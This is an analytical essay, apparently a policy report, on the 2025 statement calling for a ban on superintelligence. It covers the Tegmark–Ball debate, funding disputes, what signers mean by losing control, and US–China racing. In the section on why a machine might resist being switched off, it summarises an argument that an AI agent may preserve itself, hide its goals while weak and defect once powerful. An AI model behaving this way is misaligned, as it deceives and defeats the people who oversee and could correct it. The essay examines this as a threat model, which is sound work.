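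Tegmark compared the statement to the campaign against child labour, in which people called for an end to the practice before anyone had defined "child" or "labour", and legislators settled the details later. Ball answered that restrictions on child labour were far easier to put into practice, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of intelligence itself. Mowshowitz wasn't convinced that the difference in practicality mattered. It matters to whether a ban would work, but it doesn't show that people must have a plan before they may object. Campaigners against child labour could point to existing factories that employed children, whereas nobody can yet point to a superintelligence. Still, Tegmark's comparison defeats the complaint that the statement is too vague to sign, because most successful reform movements began before the legal details were settled.

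Ball's claim that enforcement requires unchecked power is harder to assess. Another participant, whom Mowshowitz calls Simeon, replied that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without concentrating power. Human cloning is an example, though the rewards for breaking that ban are much smaller than those for building superintelligence.

Some campaigners have proposed a treaty to fill the gap. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants AI development halted, proposes one that states would enforce themselves. He admits that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work, and his possible penalties for violators range from sanctions to the destruction of infrastructure. This plan requires no world government, so Ball's third step does not follow from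 his second. But a signatory would accept that other countries might destroy data centres to enforce the ban. Ball was surely right that few people would feel nice signing that, and it might be especially difficult for Bannon, whose politics begin with national sovereignty.

Mowshowitz objects that Ball and Krishnan offer only two choices, a global tyranny or building superintelligence as soon as anyone can, and that the second "does not feel like a nice policy to sign" either. Ball's alternative is practical work that improves the outcome incrementally. Mowshowitz favours that too but doubts it will be enough.

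### What would the law forbid?

Ball had offered to discuss all this with Tegmark live. They debated on Doom Debates, the podcast of Liron Shapira, who campaigns to raise awareness of the risk of extinction from AI. *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025) came out on 21 November, and another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, re-released the debate on 10 December.

Ball argued that laws require planes and medicines to meet standards, and that a law against superintelligence would have to define it. In Shapira's transcript, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, he described an imaginary GPT-7 that had largely solved mathematics, sped up AI research, and was better than any person at coding and legal reasoning. He expected something like it by about 2030 and didn't think it would be dangerous. He thought a law forbidding it would deprive people of cures and discoveries without making them safer.

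GPT-7, as Ball describes it, might not meet the preamble's definition of superintelligence, because a machine could excel at mathematics, science, code and law and still be a mediocre negotiator or military planner. But legislators don't have to adopt FLI's wording, and the first American attempt bears out Ball's fear. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's September 2026 bill summary, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which easily covers GPT-7. ITIF (2026) called the proposed ban "a profound mistake", and its objection about lost progress is stronger against this bill than against the statement.

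Tegmark answered that the law need not define superintelligence. It could list the harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the US government, and require companies to show that a powerful system would not cause them. He wanted an "FDA for AI". He also repeated the wrong figure for American thalidomide victims, so the mistake on Beck's programme was very likely his own rather than the transcriber's.

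This is a good reply to the problem of definition, but it changes the proposal. Ball noticed at once and asked whether Tegmark now wanted a licensing regime instead of a ban. Tegmark said it would be much like the rules for other technologies. At the end Ball observed, correctly, that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement itself. Tegmark could fairly say that a rule against releasing anything uncontrollable would in practice ban superintelligence until somebody learned to control it. But the rule he described does not require public consent, the condition that mattered most to Bannon.

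Ball also thought that a regulator with such a broad subject would not limit itself to preventing catastrophe. Workers and companies that stood to lose from AI would press it to reject systems that threatened jobs, and it would end up protecting incumbents. He predicted that many signers had much vaguer worries than Tegmark's. Tegmark agreed, and said he had talked to many of the first signers and heard many different reasons.

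To separate the two problems, Ball imagined a law under which the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. He wouldn't support the law, but its results wouldn't bother him. He expected the justices to clear a useful model like GPT-7 unanimously. He feared a panel of union representatives and other interested parties deciding a vaguer question. Tegmark then said he would be "very happy" to start with a single requirement, a quantitative case that a system won't overthrow the government.

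The two men were close to agreement on this point, which is the most useful result of the debate. A law that required only a certificate that the machine won't overthrow the government would avoid most of what Ball disliked, but it would also disappoint much of the coalition behind the statement. Bannon, for example, wants to protect jobs and thinks that building superintelligence is blasphemous, and the certificate would address neither concern.

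### Testing what nobody may build

Ball said "you have to actually build the thing to some extent" to learn whether a superintelligence is safe. This was his strongest argument, and Tegmark never fully answered it.

Tegmark cited the rules in other industries. A drug company has to run clinical trials before it can sell a medicine. A company that wants to build a nuclear reactor has to calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it gets permission to start. Biologists need advance approval and a laboratory with suitable containment to study dangerous viruses.

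Drug trials are the worst fit, because the statement calls for a ban on development, which would leave nothing to test. The reactor is a closer fit, since its designers do the calculation before they build, using their understanding of the physics and measurements of how often pumps and valves fail. Ball made a similar point about aircraft. Regulators check things like the chemistry of the engine turbines, and never ask a manufacturer to prove that a plane won't crash. Ball asked what the equivalent checks would be for a system designed to do almost anything.

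Tegmark offered one calculation, which he had done with three graduate students. They studied what he called the most popular approach to controlling superintelligence, in which people use AI systems to help supervise more powerful ones. In their most optimistic scenario, the approach failed 92 percent of the time. Researchers can therefore learn something about control without building a superintelligence, but such a result depends heavily on its assumptions. A broad scientific consensus seems unlikely to form around a calculation that nobody has been able to test.

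The virus laboratory is a model for a better solution. Governments could forbid ordinary companies to build superintelligence and let licensed researchers work on parts of the problem under containment. Ball would reply that this creates the "specially sanctioned group" he had warned about. But there could be several groups, just as many countries have high-containment laboratories and no global cartel runs them. Containment might still fail against a system better than its keepers at finding a way out, and neither man spent long on that problem.

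Ball's paraphrase also makes the test stricter than it is. "Until proven safe" suggests that one doubter could keep the ban in place forever, but the statement requires broad scientific consensus. Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, doesn't think anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe. He wants the risk reduced to an acceptable level, as with most other things. The statement could have set that standard, which would have given Ball less to object to.

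### How much danger would justify it?

Ball and Tegmark's argument about regulation reflected a disagreement about the odds of disaster. Shapira asked both men how likely disaster was if governments did little more than they already had. Ball put the chance that AI systems would take control and kill large numbers of people at about 0.01 percent. Tegmark said that without anything like an FDA for AI, the chance of losing control was over 90 percent. The two estimates aren't for quite the same event, since people could lose control without dying.

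Shapira concluded that each man's policy follows from his estimate of the probability of disaster. That is mostly right, but Ball's estimate supports his policy less than it seems to. If the disaster killed everyone, a 0.01 percent chance of it would mean about 800,000 expected deaths. Most governments would regulate an industry that killed that many people. Ball can reply that AI may save more lives than that, and that a ban would prevent it from doing so.

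Ball also argued that every general-purpose technology improves itself in some sense, since people use iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers, and that none of these loops has ever led to runaway improvement. Tegmark replied that people had always been in the loop to slow it down, whereas a nuclear chain reaction involves no people and goes fast. His reply answers the historical argument, because people did the work in all of Ball's precedents, but it doesn't show how fast an AI system would improve itself without them.

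Ball also suspected that no major laboratory would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide wouldn't have sold it either if they had known what it did. Tegmark's argument was stronger, because well-meaning companies can still not know what their products will do.

Ball conceded most on liability, which he normally relies on first. He thinks companies should be free to release new technology as long as they aren't reckless, and that the people it harms should sue. Tegmark asked, "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Ball accepted that lawsuits don't help in that case, or in a pandemic whose damages exceed any company's wealth, and that such risks are a classic reason for other kinds of policy. He prefers controls at physical bottlenecks. For instance, companies that make DNA to order can screen what customers ask for,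 a policy he had worked on in government. Screening could stop somebody who used AI to design a virus, but it would be less useful against an AI system that escaped control and didn't need a virus.

Ball expected general safety standards for AI to develop over a decade or more, as people gained experience. Tegmark asked whether superintelligence might come first. "Maybe. Yes," Ball said. That answer is alarming to anyone who thinks the danger is real, but it is more acceptable to Ball, who told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy "is sort of meant to be reactive". Wiblin adds that Ball thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within twenty years, so he can't defend waiting by saying it will never come.

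Ball himself fears tyranny, which he described as a state run by a few people who control a tool of violence, with a protected middle class below them and a large underclass with little practical power over their own lives. He thinks this is quite likely and that licensing would make it more likely. That also answers Alexander's question about why a global enforcer might be worse than doing nothing. If tyranny is a serious possibility and extinction is a remote one, it makes sense to worry more about the body that enforces the ban.

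Ball and Bannon both fear a small group that owns the decisive technology and answers to nobody. Ball expects the government to create that group by handing out licences, while Bannon thinks four or five companies already form one because no law restrains them. Bannon also wants the public to have a veto, whereas Ball reminded listeners that America's founders distrusted "raw democratic impulse" and made new laws hard to pass.

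### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November Sacks wrote on X that Americans distrust AI because somebody has paid to make them distrust it. He did not argue about enforcement or testing. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported on 10 November that Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a $1 billion network financed by effective altruist billionaires. His source was Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher on technology and culture who has mapped hundreds of organisations that want AI strictly regulated or halted. She traces much of their money to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn of Skype; Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was convicted of fraud after his exchange, FTX, collapsed.

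The donors and the money are real. Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's organisation and by far the largest funder on Weiss-Blatt's map, defended its work to Roytburg as thoughtful and nonpartisan and did not dispute the total. But the billion dollars is what these donors have spent on studying or reducing the risk that AI destroys humanity, while Sacks treated it as the budget of a publicity campaign. Some of it paid for technical research, and Roytburg notes that Open Philanthropy has funded work at OpenAI and Anthropic, which would be strange if the money were meant for propaganda against AI.

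There is also little evidence that the money caused the distrust. Sacks cited a survey in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought that AI did more good than harm. The survey doesn't show what caused that gap. China's government promotes AI and controls the press, which could explain part of it. Sacks himself said two months later that optimism was lower across Western countries, so the donors would have needed to persuade people in those countries too.

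Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which the billionaires don't talk about. His point was stronger in 2025 than after the September 2026 polls showed public fear about human survival. But months of news about AI are more likely to have caused that fear than a grant from Moskovitz.

#### Does the charge fit FLI, Bannon or Beck?

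It partly fits FLI. Tallinn was an early supporter, and in 2021 Buterin gave the institute cryptocurrency then worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Two of the four donors on the list therefore helped fund the organisation that wrote the statement, recruited its signers and commissioned the accompanying poll.

However, the label combines two groups with different aims into one supposed complex. Some people who worry about AI want a careful company or country to build superintelligence first. Others, including Tegmark, want nobody to race toward it. Tegmark hoped that the statement would separate the two groups. Much of the effective altruists' money and influence is with the first group, and the statement's proposed prohibition would have stopped the companies that group favours.

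Roytburg's account doesn't connect the money with Bannon or Beck, and both men had taken up the subject years before the statement. FLI's donors probably did help get the two men's names onto the list, since they pay for the staff who approach people and write press releases. Most petitions work this way, and it is different from paying people to hold opinions they already held.

Sacks also has money at stake. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that plainly dislikes him, lists investments by his firm, Craft Ventures, in the AI coding company Replit and the weapons maker Anduril. If having rich backers discredited an opinion about AI, his would be discredited too. Adelstein said the fact that some wealthy people think a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it", and the same reasoning applies to Sacks's opinion.

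### Four factions and a change of office

On 19 January 2026, Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell of the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, told Bannon's listeners that three coalitions had united against Andreessen's accelerationists. Perrotta reports that she described populists who wanted to protect jobs and rebuild manufacturing, a national security group worried about Chinese influence in AI, and a pro-family group that talked about pornographic deepfakes and chatbots that had encouraged children to kill themselves. Bannon called it "by far the most vicious" fight he had seen in Washington.

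None of the three groups, as she described them, was worried about superintelligence or loss of control. Bannon's allies in the White House opposed the same people as the statement did, but for the reasons that had defeated the moratorium in July. The count of three to one also makes Bannon's side look stronger than it was, because Mitchell was a guest on his show and a president can listen to the smallest group. The national security group might be the first to leave the alliance, because somebody who fears China could easily conclude that America should build AI faster.

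Two days later at Davos, Sacks called the doomers' outlook a "self-inflicted injury" and worried about 1,200 different state laws on AI, according to Bove (2026) in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*. On 26 March, Bose reported for Reuters that Sacks was stepping down as AI and crypto adviser because he had used up the 130 days a year allowed to a special government employee. He became co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology. *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Krishnan was to leave at the end of June to start his own AI policy institution.

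Sacks lost his office but kept much of his influence. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes him as a powerful outside adviser who can still talk to Trump directly. In the spring the White House considered a 90-day review of the most capable models before their release. Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was far too long in AI, and Trump weakened the plan. Sacks sits on the council with Andreessen, Mark Zuckerberg and David Friedberg, one of his co-hosts on the investors' podcast *All-In*.

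In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning about extinction, and Sacks returned to his argument from November 2025. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he suggested somebody had "orchestrated" the resignation. He and his co-hosts spent much of an episode on the "doomer" campaign they saw behind the reaction, and Trump told their conference that fears of an AI catastrophe were a "hoax". Basu reports that people inside the AI laboratories feared that safety warnings would come to be seen as anti-Trump politics. Bannon and Beck are useful to FLI mainly because it is difficult to call them Democrats.

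Sacks accepted voluntary caution but objected to the government imposing it. When Altman and Amodei talked about slowing down, he told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted the companies held in check by product liability instead of a system of approvals. Ball had already admitted to Tegmark that liability is no help if everyone is dead. Sacks's advice also does not address the competitive pressure that Tegmark believed had kept the company heads from signing.

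Sacks's old job stayed open until October. NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reported on 4 October that Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, would also lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for all AI, so in the White House's usage a ban on superintelligence would now cover chatbots. Ball had complained that nobody could agree what the word meant, and Trump's usage has made that problem worse.

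Clayton's background is in law and financial regulation, not venture capital, and he calls the technology a national security issue. But he is no closer to Bannon than Sacks was on the question the statement raised. In September he said no American should think a pause was a good strategy, because other countries would keep building.

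## Did the signers mean the same thing by losing control?

Tegmark told Ball that the first signers had given him many different reasons for signing. A good number talked about losing control, but the phrase can describe at least three dangers.

The scientists usually mean losing control of the machine itself. Bannon more often means concentrated power, with citizens losing control of their country to the companies that own the technology. Other signers fear that human beings will lose their standing or their nature by merging with machines or being replaced by them.

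Any of these could happen without the others. An obedient superintelligence could make its owner more powerful than any king, while one that escaped its owner's control would leave the owner as helpless as everyone else. Voters could also remain in charge of a machine that did exactly what they wanted and still not be needed for anything, because it could do everything better than they could.

The Future of Life Institute worded its preamble broadly enough to cover all three. It mentions "losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control" without specifying whose control, or control over what.

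### Why a machine might resist being switched off

Bengio had published a full version of the technical argument eight months before the launch. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, are mainly worried about agents, systems that make plans and act on them to achieve goals. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers can't list every outcome they would find unacceptable, so an agent may follow the letter of its instructions in a way that nobody wanted, as people do when they find a loophole in a law. Even if the instructions are perfect, training may give the agent a different goal that happens to produce the right behaviour during tests.
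2. An agent is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running. It therefore has a reason to preserve itself, even if nobody intended that.
3. People who can switch it off stand in its way. While it is weaker than they are, its best strategy is to hide its goals and appear obedient.
4. Once it is strong enough to win a conflict, it no longer needs to pretend, or to keep any bargain it made with people when it depended on them.

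The point about self-preservation requires only a goal and enough intelligence to see what would interfere with it. The last step requires more, because an agent would have to become much stronger than the people and other machines guarding it. The authors consider whether people and AI might settle into a stable relationship, like a predator that would starve if it hunted its prey to extinction. They think an invasive species is a better comparison, because companies are designing AI to do what people do now, and an invasive species doesn't need the native species it displaces.

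Bengio and colleagues don't claim to know how likely any of this is. They argue that nobody has shown it to be impossible, and that an extremely severe danger calls for caution even when its probability is unknown. Ball could accept that all four steps are possible and still think his 0.01 percent estimate was about right.

The argument does not depend on who owns the machine, but the owners affect whether anyone builds it. The authors list profit, military rivalry and the desire for power among the reasons people might take the risk. They add that a few people would be happy to see AI replace humanity and might deliberately give a system a goal of self-preservation. On this account, the things Bannon complains about contribute to the danger Bengio fears.

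In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) connects loss of control with replacement. He writes that people are so effective because they combine intelligence, generality and autonomy. AI systems at the time lacked at least one of these. A machine with high levels of all three could work without human supervision, and Aguirre thinks the same combination would let digital systems replace people wholesale.

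Bengio's own solution is to build AI without goals. He and his co-authors propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate how likely various answers are to be true, but would not act. It could speed up medical research, or check what an agent was about to do and block anything too dangerous. It might eventually help scientists build a superintelligence safely. Bengio and his co-authors admit that somebody could turn it into an agent by asking it what to do next, following the answer, reporting the result and asking again. Preventing that would take laws and security as well as good design.

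### The signers in their own words

The table below compares seven signers, using comments from FLI's press release and, for the two broadcasters, their own interviews. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland who has spent much of her career on human rights, represents the progressives. The column on what would satisfy each person is partly inferred, since most have not said what would change their minds.

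| Signer | Own words | Main danger | What would probably satisfy them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bannon | "Who controls the country?" | Concentrated power, then replacement | A decision by the American people and the breakup of the companies; perhaps nothing, on religious grounds | Blaze Media |
| Beck | "It will become a master and not a tool" | Loss of control | AI that remains a tool | *Is Silicon Valley creating our cyborg replacements?!* |
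| Bengio | "fundamentally incapable of harming people" | Loss of control, and misuse | A design that scientists know to be safe, and a stronger say for the public | Hardin |
| Russell | "a significant chance to cause human extinction" | Loss of control | Adequate safety measures | Hardin |
| Moore | "unacceptably dangerous and immoral" | Loss of control, with a moral objection | Powerful tools for particular problems; perhaps never a superintelligence | Hardin |
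| Kim | "machines and mechanisms we cannot control" | Loss of control | Clear moral limits and no race | Hardin |
| Robinson | "the very foundations of our common humanity" | Replacement | AI that serves dignity and justice | Hardin |

Five of the seven describe a machine that people can't control, so the scientists' meaning is the most common. Beck is closer to Russell than to Bannon. Robinson's comment doesn't mention a runaway machine. Bannon is the hardest to place because he uses all three meanings, sometimes within a minute. In one answer to Becker, he went from AI companies with no guardrails to enhanced children and then to the mockery of God.

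Some of the similarity in wording may come from FLI. Moore, an evangelical minister, and Yuval Noah Harari, a secular historian, both call superintelligence "completely unnecessary" in the release and, like the preamble, contrast it with useful AI tools. People who comment on a text tend to borrow its vocabulary, so the shared phrases are weak evidence that the two men reached the same view independently.

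The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt also contrasts superintelligence with tools. In Hardin's release, he complains about AI that imitates people, grooms children and makes "zillions of dollars serving ads", and he claims that this is what the companies mean by superintelligence. None of that requires a machine smarter than everyone, so FLI's prohibition would still allow companies to sell all of those products.

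### A controllable machine with one owner

Suppose scientists broadly agree that a certain design for a superintelligence is controllable. The system would obey its owner, accept corrections and shut down on command. One company would own it, and that company now asks the signers to let the project go ahead.

The statement's safety condition requires scientists to agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably". A company can say it has met this condition because somebody will be in control. An opponent can reply that a machine is not safe if its owner can use it against everyone else. The wording supports either reading because it doesn't specify who must be in control.

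Many of the signers' comments don't specify who "we" are. Kim is against machines "we cannot control". Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, wants to ensure that "we control technology and it does not control us". When the danger is a runaway machine, "we" can mean all of humanity, because everyone would lose together. If a company controlled the machine, "we" would be its board of directors.

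Russell could probably let the company proceed under the safety condition. He may well dislike monopolies, but in his comment he asks only for adequate safety measures against extinction, and this company has them.

Bengio could not, at least not yet. In his comment for Hardin's release, he wants systems that can't harm people "whether through misalignment or malicious use", and an owner who ordered the machine to rig an election would be using it maliciously. He could therefore object without mentioning public consent. But a machine that refused such an order would not be fully under its owner's control. Somebody would have to decide which orders it should refuse, and computer scientists can't decide that alone.

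Beck would doubt that the case could arise, because he thinks nobody will ever control a superintelligence. The actor Stephen Fry goes further by defining superintelligence as a power "that we could neither understand nor control". If Beck did accept the scientists' verdict, he would find that the machine was a tool after all, but one his listeners did not control. He would then have to rely on the second condition, strong public buy-in.

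Success in safety research is what people who fear loss of control want most, but it should worry people who fear concentrated power, such as Bannon. A company that fears its own AI has some reason to hold back, and it loses that reason once it is certain the AI will obey.

Moore's position depends on what he means by "immoral". He might mean that it is wrong to gamble with everyone's lives, and proof of safety would then remove his objection. His complaint about machines "that nobody knows how to control" fits that reading. But he lists immorality separately from danger, and he may think, like Bannon, that people should not make such a thing at all. If so, no scientific finding could satisfy him. He could vote against the machine under the consent condition, but if he lost, the text he signed would give him no further grounds to object. Kim is less categorical. He asks for "morally informed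 parameters". Scientists can't supply these by agreeing that the machine can be switched off, but a legislature perhaps could.

Robinson would also need the public to refuse, unless the company could show that its machine served dignity and justice.

The public might not refuse. In FLI's poll, 34 percent wanted safety and control confirmed first, and 16 percent were already willing to let companies go ahead. If the scientists' agreement satisfied the first group, the two together would make up about half the country. The other 16 percent, whose answer was ambiguous, could turn that into a clear majority. FLI hasn't defined "strong" public buy-in, so Bannon could argue that half is not enough. The company could also use highly persuasive AI to campaign for approval, an ability Bengio and colleagues consider dangerous.

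#### Would a different owner help?

This question stopped being hypothetical in June 2026. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters, apparently referring to the American people. At the time, *War Room* was running episode after episode against the power of a few unelected technologists.

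Public ownership would give the nation the profits and some of the votes, but it might not settle the worry about concentrated power. Beck had rejected Sanders's version of the idea because it gave the government too much power. Bannon's view is harder to predict. He had wanted Trump to nationalise Musk's rocket company, but he also told Becker that joining private power to state power was "kind of the Chinese Communist Party's model". For Bengio and Russell, public ownership would hardly matter, because if a company's engineers couldn't control a machine, the government couldn't either.

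If Aguirre is right, it would not matter who owned a superintelligence. In the subtitle of his study *Control Inversion*, which FLI advertises on the same page as Hardin's release, he says that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". On this view, the company would only think it owned the machine, and its directors would be giving up their own power along with everyone else's.

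Aguirre's argument is probably the best one for bringing Bannon and the scientists together, because the people Bannon opposes would lose as well. It also contradicts part of his story, in which Musk and Altman know what they are doing and stand to rule the world. The argument holds only while nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. Once scientists agreed that somebody could, Bannon would be right to ask who could control it.

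### How Tegmark explained it to different audiences

Around the launch, Tegmark had to explain the statement both to the general public and to the two broadcasters' audiences. He told the Associated Press that competition had trapped the company heads in a "race to the bottom". "I really empathize for them, frankly," he said in the report, which CBS News ran.

He was harsher on the two programmes. On *War Room* he talked about oligarchs and about atheists building a digital god, which is close to how Bannon describes them. He told Beck's listeners that "a bunch of dudes in San Francisco" who had drunk too much Red Bull should not be making decisions for everyone else.

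In the transcript of Beck's programme, *Is Silicon Valley creating our cyborg replacements?!*, Beck introduced religion by saying that Altman believed he was creating God. Tegmark neither agreed nor objected. He offered to explain what Altman wanted, read from the essay about merging with machines, and asked who had consulted the listeners about it. He mentioned a machine that nobody could control only later, while answering a point about China, and never explained why such a machine might resist its makers. Beck's audience therefore heard first about replacement and consent, and much less about the technical argument that had persuaded Bengio.

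Tegmark also had an argument for people who dislike regulation. He pointed out that a restaurant across the street from an AI company has to pass a health inspection before it can sell a sandwich, and said that exempting the AI company from any safety standard would be "corporate welfare". A believer in small government could see regulation as ending that special favour.

The Associated Press heard about competitive pressure and Beck's listeners heard about Altman's plans for their children, but FLI combined several of these appeals for the general public. In Hardin's release, Aguirre says that the companies are out of step with what the public wants, what scientists think is safe and what religious leaders feel is right.

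Campaigners usually choose their arguments to suit the audience, and Tegmark asked all of these people to support the same sentence. His accounts are also compatible, since company bosses can be both arrogant and trapped by competition. But the accounts imply different remedies. Replacing the bosses would achieve very little if competition makes the companies reckless, but choosing better people might be enough if the problem is that atheists and oligarchs are in charge. A *War Room* listener could reasonably conclude that a superintelligence would be fine in Christian or patriotic hands, which Tegmark does not believe.

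### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) argues that people who disagree about basic values often reach "incompletely theorized agreements" about the law. They agree on a result, and perhaps on a modest reason for it, but not on the deeper principle. For example, three people can support the same law protecting an endangered species, one because they believe people have duties to nature, another because the species keeps an ecosystem stable, and a third because it might yield a medicine.

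Sunstein's best example is the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for American federal judges. Its seven members could not agree on how to rank crimes by seriousness and had too little evidence to calculate which sentences would deter people, so they based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had imposed in the past. FLI had a similar advantage in 2025 because nobody had built a superintelligence. The signers could agree to leave things as they were without first agreeing on what was wrong with building one.

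This kind of agreement let Bengio sign without calling his field's ambitions blasphemous, and let Bannon sign without accepting a scientist's opinion about the soul. Sunstein thinks leaving such questions aside is a way for people to respect each other's deepest commitments. It also lets them act without first settling their disagreements, which they may never do.

The signers' different reasons can make their agreement stronger, too. If a theologian persuaded Moore that there was nothing immoral about making an intelligent machine, he would still think it was dangerous. The reasons also overlap. Bengio says in his comment that the public should have "a much stronger say", and Bannon makes the same complaint less politely. Even the sceptical Stokes writes in Blaze Media that every battle over AI is about whether a few people or many will hold power. Bannon, Beck and Bengio all have that worry,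 but it doesn't account for Yudkowsky, who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone.

None of this makes the prohibition wise. As Sunstein points out, a rule that nobody under twenty may work would be a bad rule even if everybody agreed on what it meant. People as different as Bannon and Robinson accept the ban, but whether they are right depends on their arguments.

It is also unclear how much the signers agreed to. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, separates agreements on particular practices from agreements on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech". People who accept such a phrase may fight for generations over what it covers. The statement contains both kinds. "Don't build a superintelligence now" is fairly particular. "Safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in" are abstract, much like the "margin of safety" that American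 legislators sometimes require in a law and leave regulators to define.

*Bridging the Gap* (2021) applies Sunstein's idea to AI policy, proposing that people who worry about present harms and people who worry about distant ones cooperate on policies they both want. It cites the campaign to regulate military AI, in which FLI took part, as an example. It also warns that such agreements can be brittle because the parties have not worked out where their agreement stops, and that vague wording can produce only the appearance of agreement. It therefore recommends staying close to concrete policies. Sunstein (1995) similarly observes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that people who disagree about an abstraction tend to move to something more particular. FLI had little room to be more specific because it had kept its text minimal to attract a wide range of signers.

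Some signers knew they were overlooking differences. Mowshowitz reports that Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, would have drafted a different text but signed to avoid "the narcissism of small differences". A reader who had also signed wanted the ban to cover artificial general intelligence, arguing that anyone who had built it would need only more hardware to reach superintelligence. Both men want a line, and their disagreements are about where to draw it.

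Bannon and Bengio have a larger disagreement. Bengio hopes scientists will learn to build a superintelligence safely, while Bannon thinks building one at all would be a sin. They can both oppose it as long as nobody knows how to control such a machine. If Bengio's research succeeded, he would have a reason to lift the ban, but Bannon would have a new reason to keep it.

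## Could the United States stop without losing to China?

Bannon and Bengio agree that nobody should build a superintelligence yet, but neither can commit China to that. If Congress passed FLI's prohibition, it would bind companies in California but not those in Hangzhou. The scientists who signed the statement could leave this problem to diplomats, but Bannon could hardly do so, because a ban that let China become the dominant power this century would defeat the purpose of his politics.

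### The case for racing

An accelerationist can grant that superintelligence is dangerous and still oppose an American ban. The argument assumes that the first country to control a superintelligence would gain a military and economic lead that no other country could close. A ban would stop the American companies, which are ahead, and Chinese companies would build superintelligence somewhat later. It would be just as likely to escape its makers' control, and if it did obey them, the Chinese Communist Party would be giving the orders. The United States would have given up its chance at that lead without becoming any safer.

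Castro used this argument against Sanders's bill in a September 2026 statement for ITIF, saying that China "will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does" and that the ban would do "nothing to eliminate the underlying risks". Critics at the American Enterprise Institute pointed to Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, who in autumn 2025 announced a roadmap to artificial superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) discusses this example.

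Tegmark replies that nobody would control a superintelligence. Sanders thinks China might agree to stop, while Bannon thinks the United States can hold China back without such an agreement.

### Tegmark's two races

On Beck's programme, Tegmark distinguished two races with China. One is for economic, military, technological and cultural dominance, and countries win it by building better tools that they can control. The other is to build superintelligence first. He called this second race a "suicide race" because the winner would create something that takes power away from both countries.

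Tegmark compared this to the Cold War. America and the Soviet Union competed for economic and military strength, and America won, but they chose not to compete over who could do more nuclear damage to the other. Tegmark said that this took no trust between their leaders, because each side knew that a nuclear exchange would be suicide and knew that the other side knew it too. This is another case of common knowledge, here between two governments rather than two American politicians.

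Beck drew the conclusion himself in *Is Silicon Valley creating our cyborg replacements?!*, saying that the Chinese leaders are "control freaks" and would realise that "ASI will be running everything". Tegmark agreed emphatically. Beck had written earlier that year that if anyone had to master AGI, it had better be America. The argument suited him because he could still want America to win the race to AGI while asking everyone to drop out of the race to superintelligence.

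Some evidence supports Tegmark's view of Beijing. At a White House summit on 24 September 2026, Xi said that the two countries should ensure that AI development "is always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasts this with Trump, who had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". Xi gave up little by saying this, though, because China is behind and has an obvious interest in rules that slow the leading country.

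The Party's love of control could also lead it to pursue superintelligence, since it would very much like a machine it could command. It would not knowingly build one it couldn't, so its choice depends on whether it believes the engineers who say they can keep the machine obedient. Alibaba felt able to announce its roadmap in public, which is evidence against the idea that Beijing already sees superintelligence as suicide.

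The Cold War is a less reassuring precedent than Tegmark suggested. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and refrained only from using them, while FLI wants countries not to build superintelligence at all. Governments also knew from Hiroshima what nuclear weapons do. Because nobody has seen a superintelligence, a government can much more easily persuade itself that its own would be safe.

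Bannon's plan is to make China unable to build a superintelligence, because he is unwilling to rely on the Chinese Communist Party's judgment about whether to build one.

### A game for two countries

The disagreement is easier to follow as a game in which each country chooses to race or stop without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs in this table are invented, and only their order and rough size matter. The American payoff comes first in each pair. When both countries race, each has an even chance of winning 10, minus 2 for the cost of racing.

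| United States | China | Winner keeps control | Winner loses control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Races | Stops | 10, 0 | −100, −100 |
| Stops | Races | 0, 10 | −100, −100 |
| Races | Races | 3, 3 | −100, −100 |

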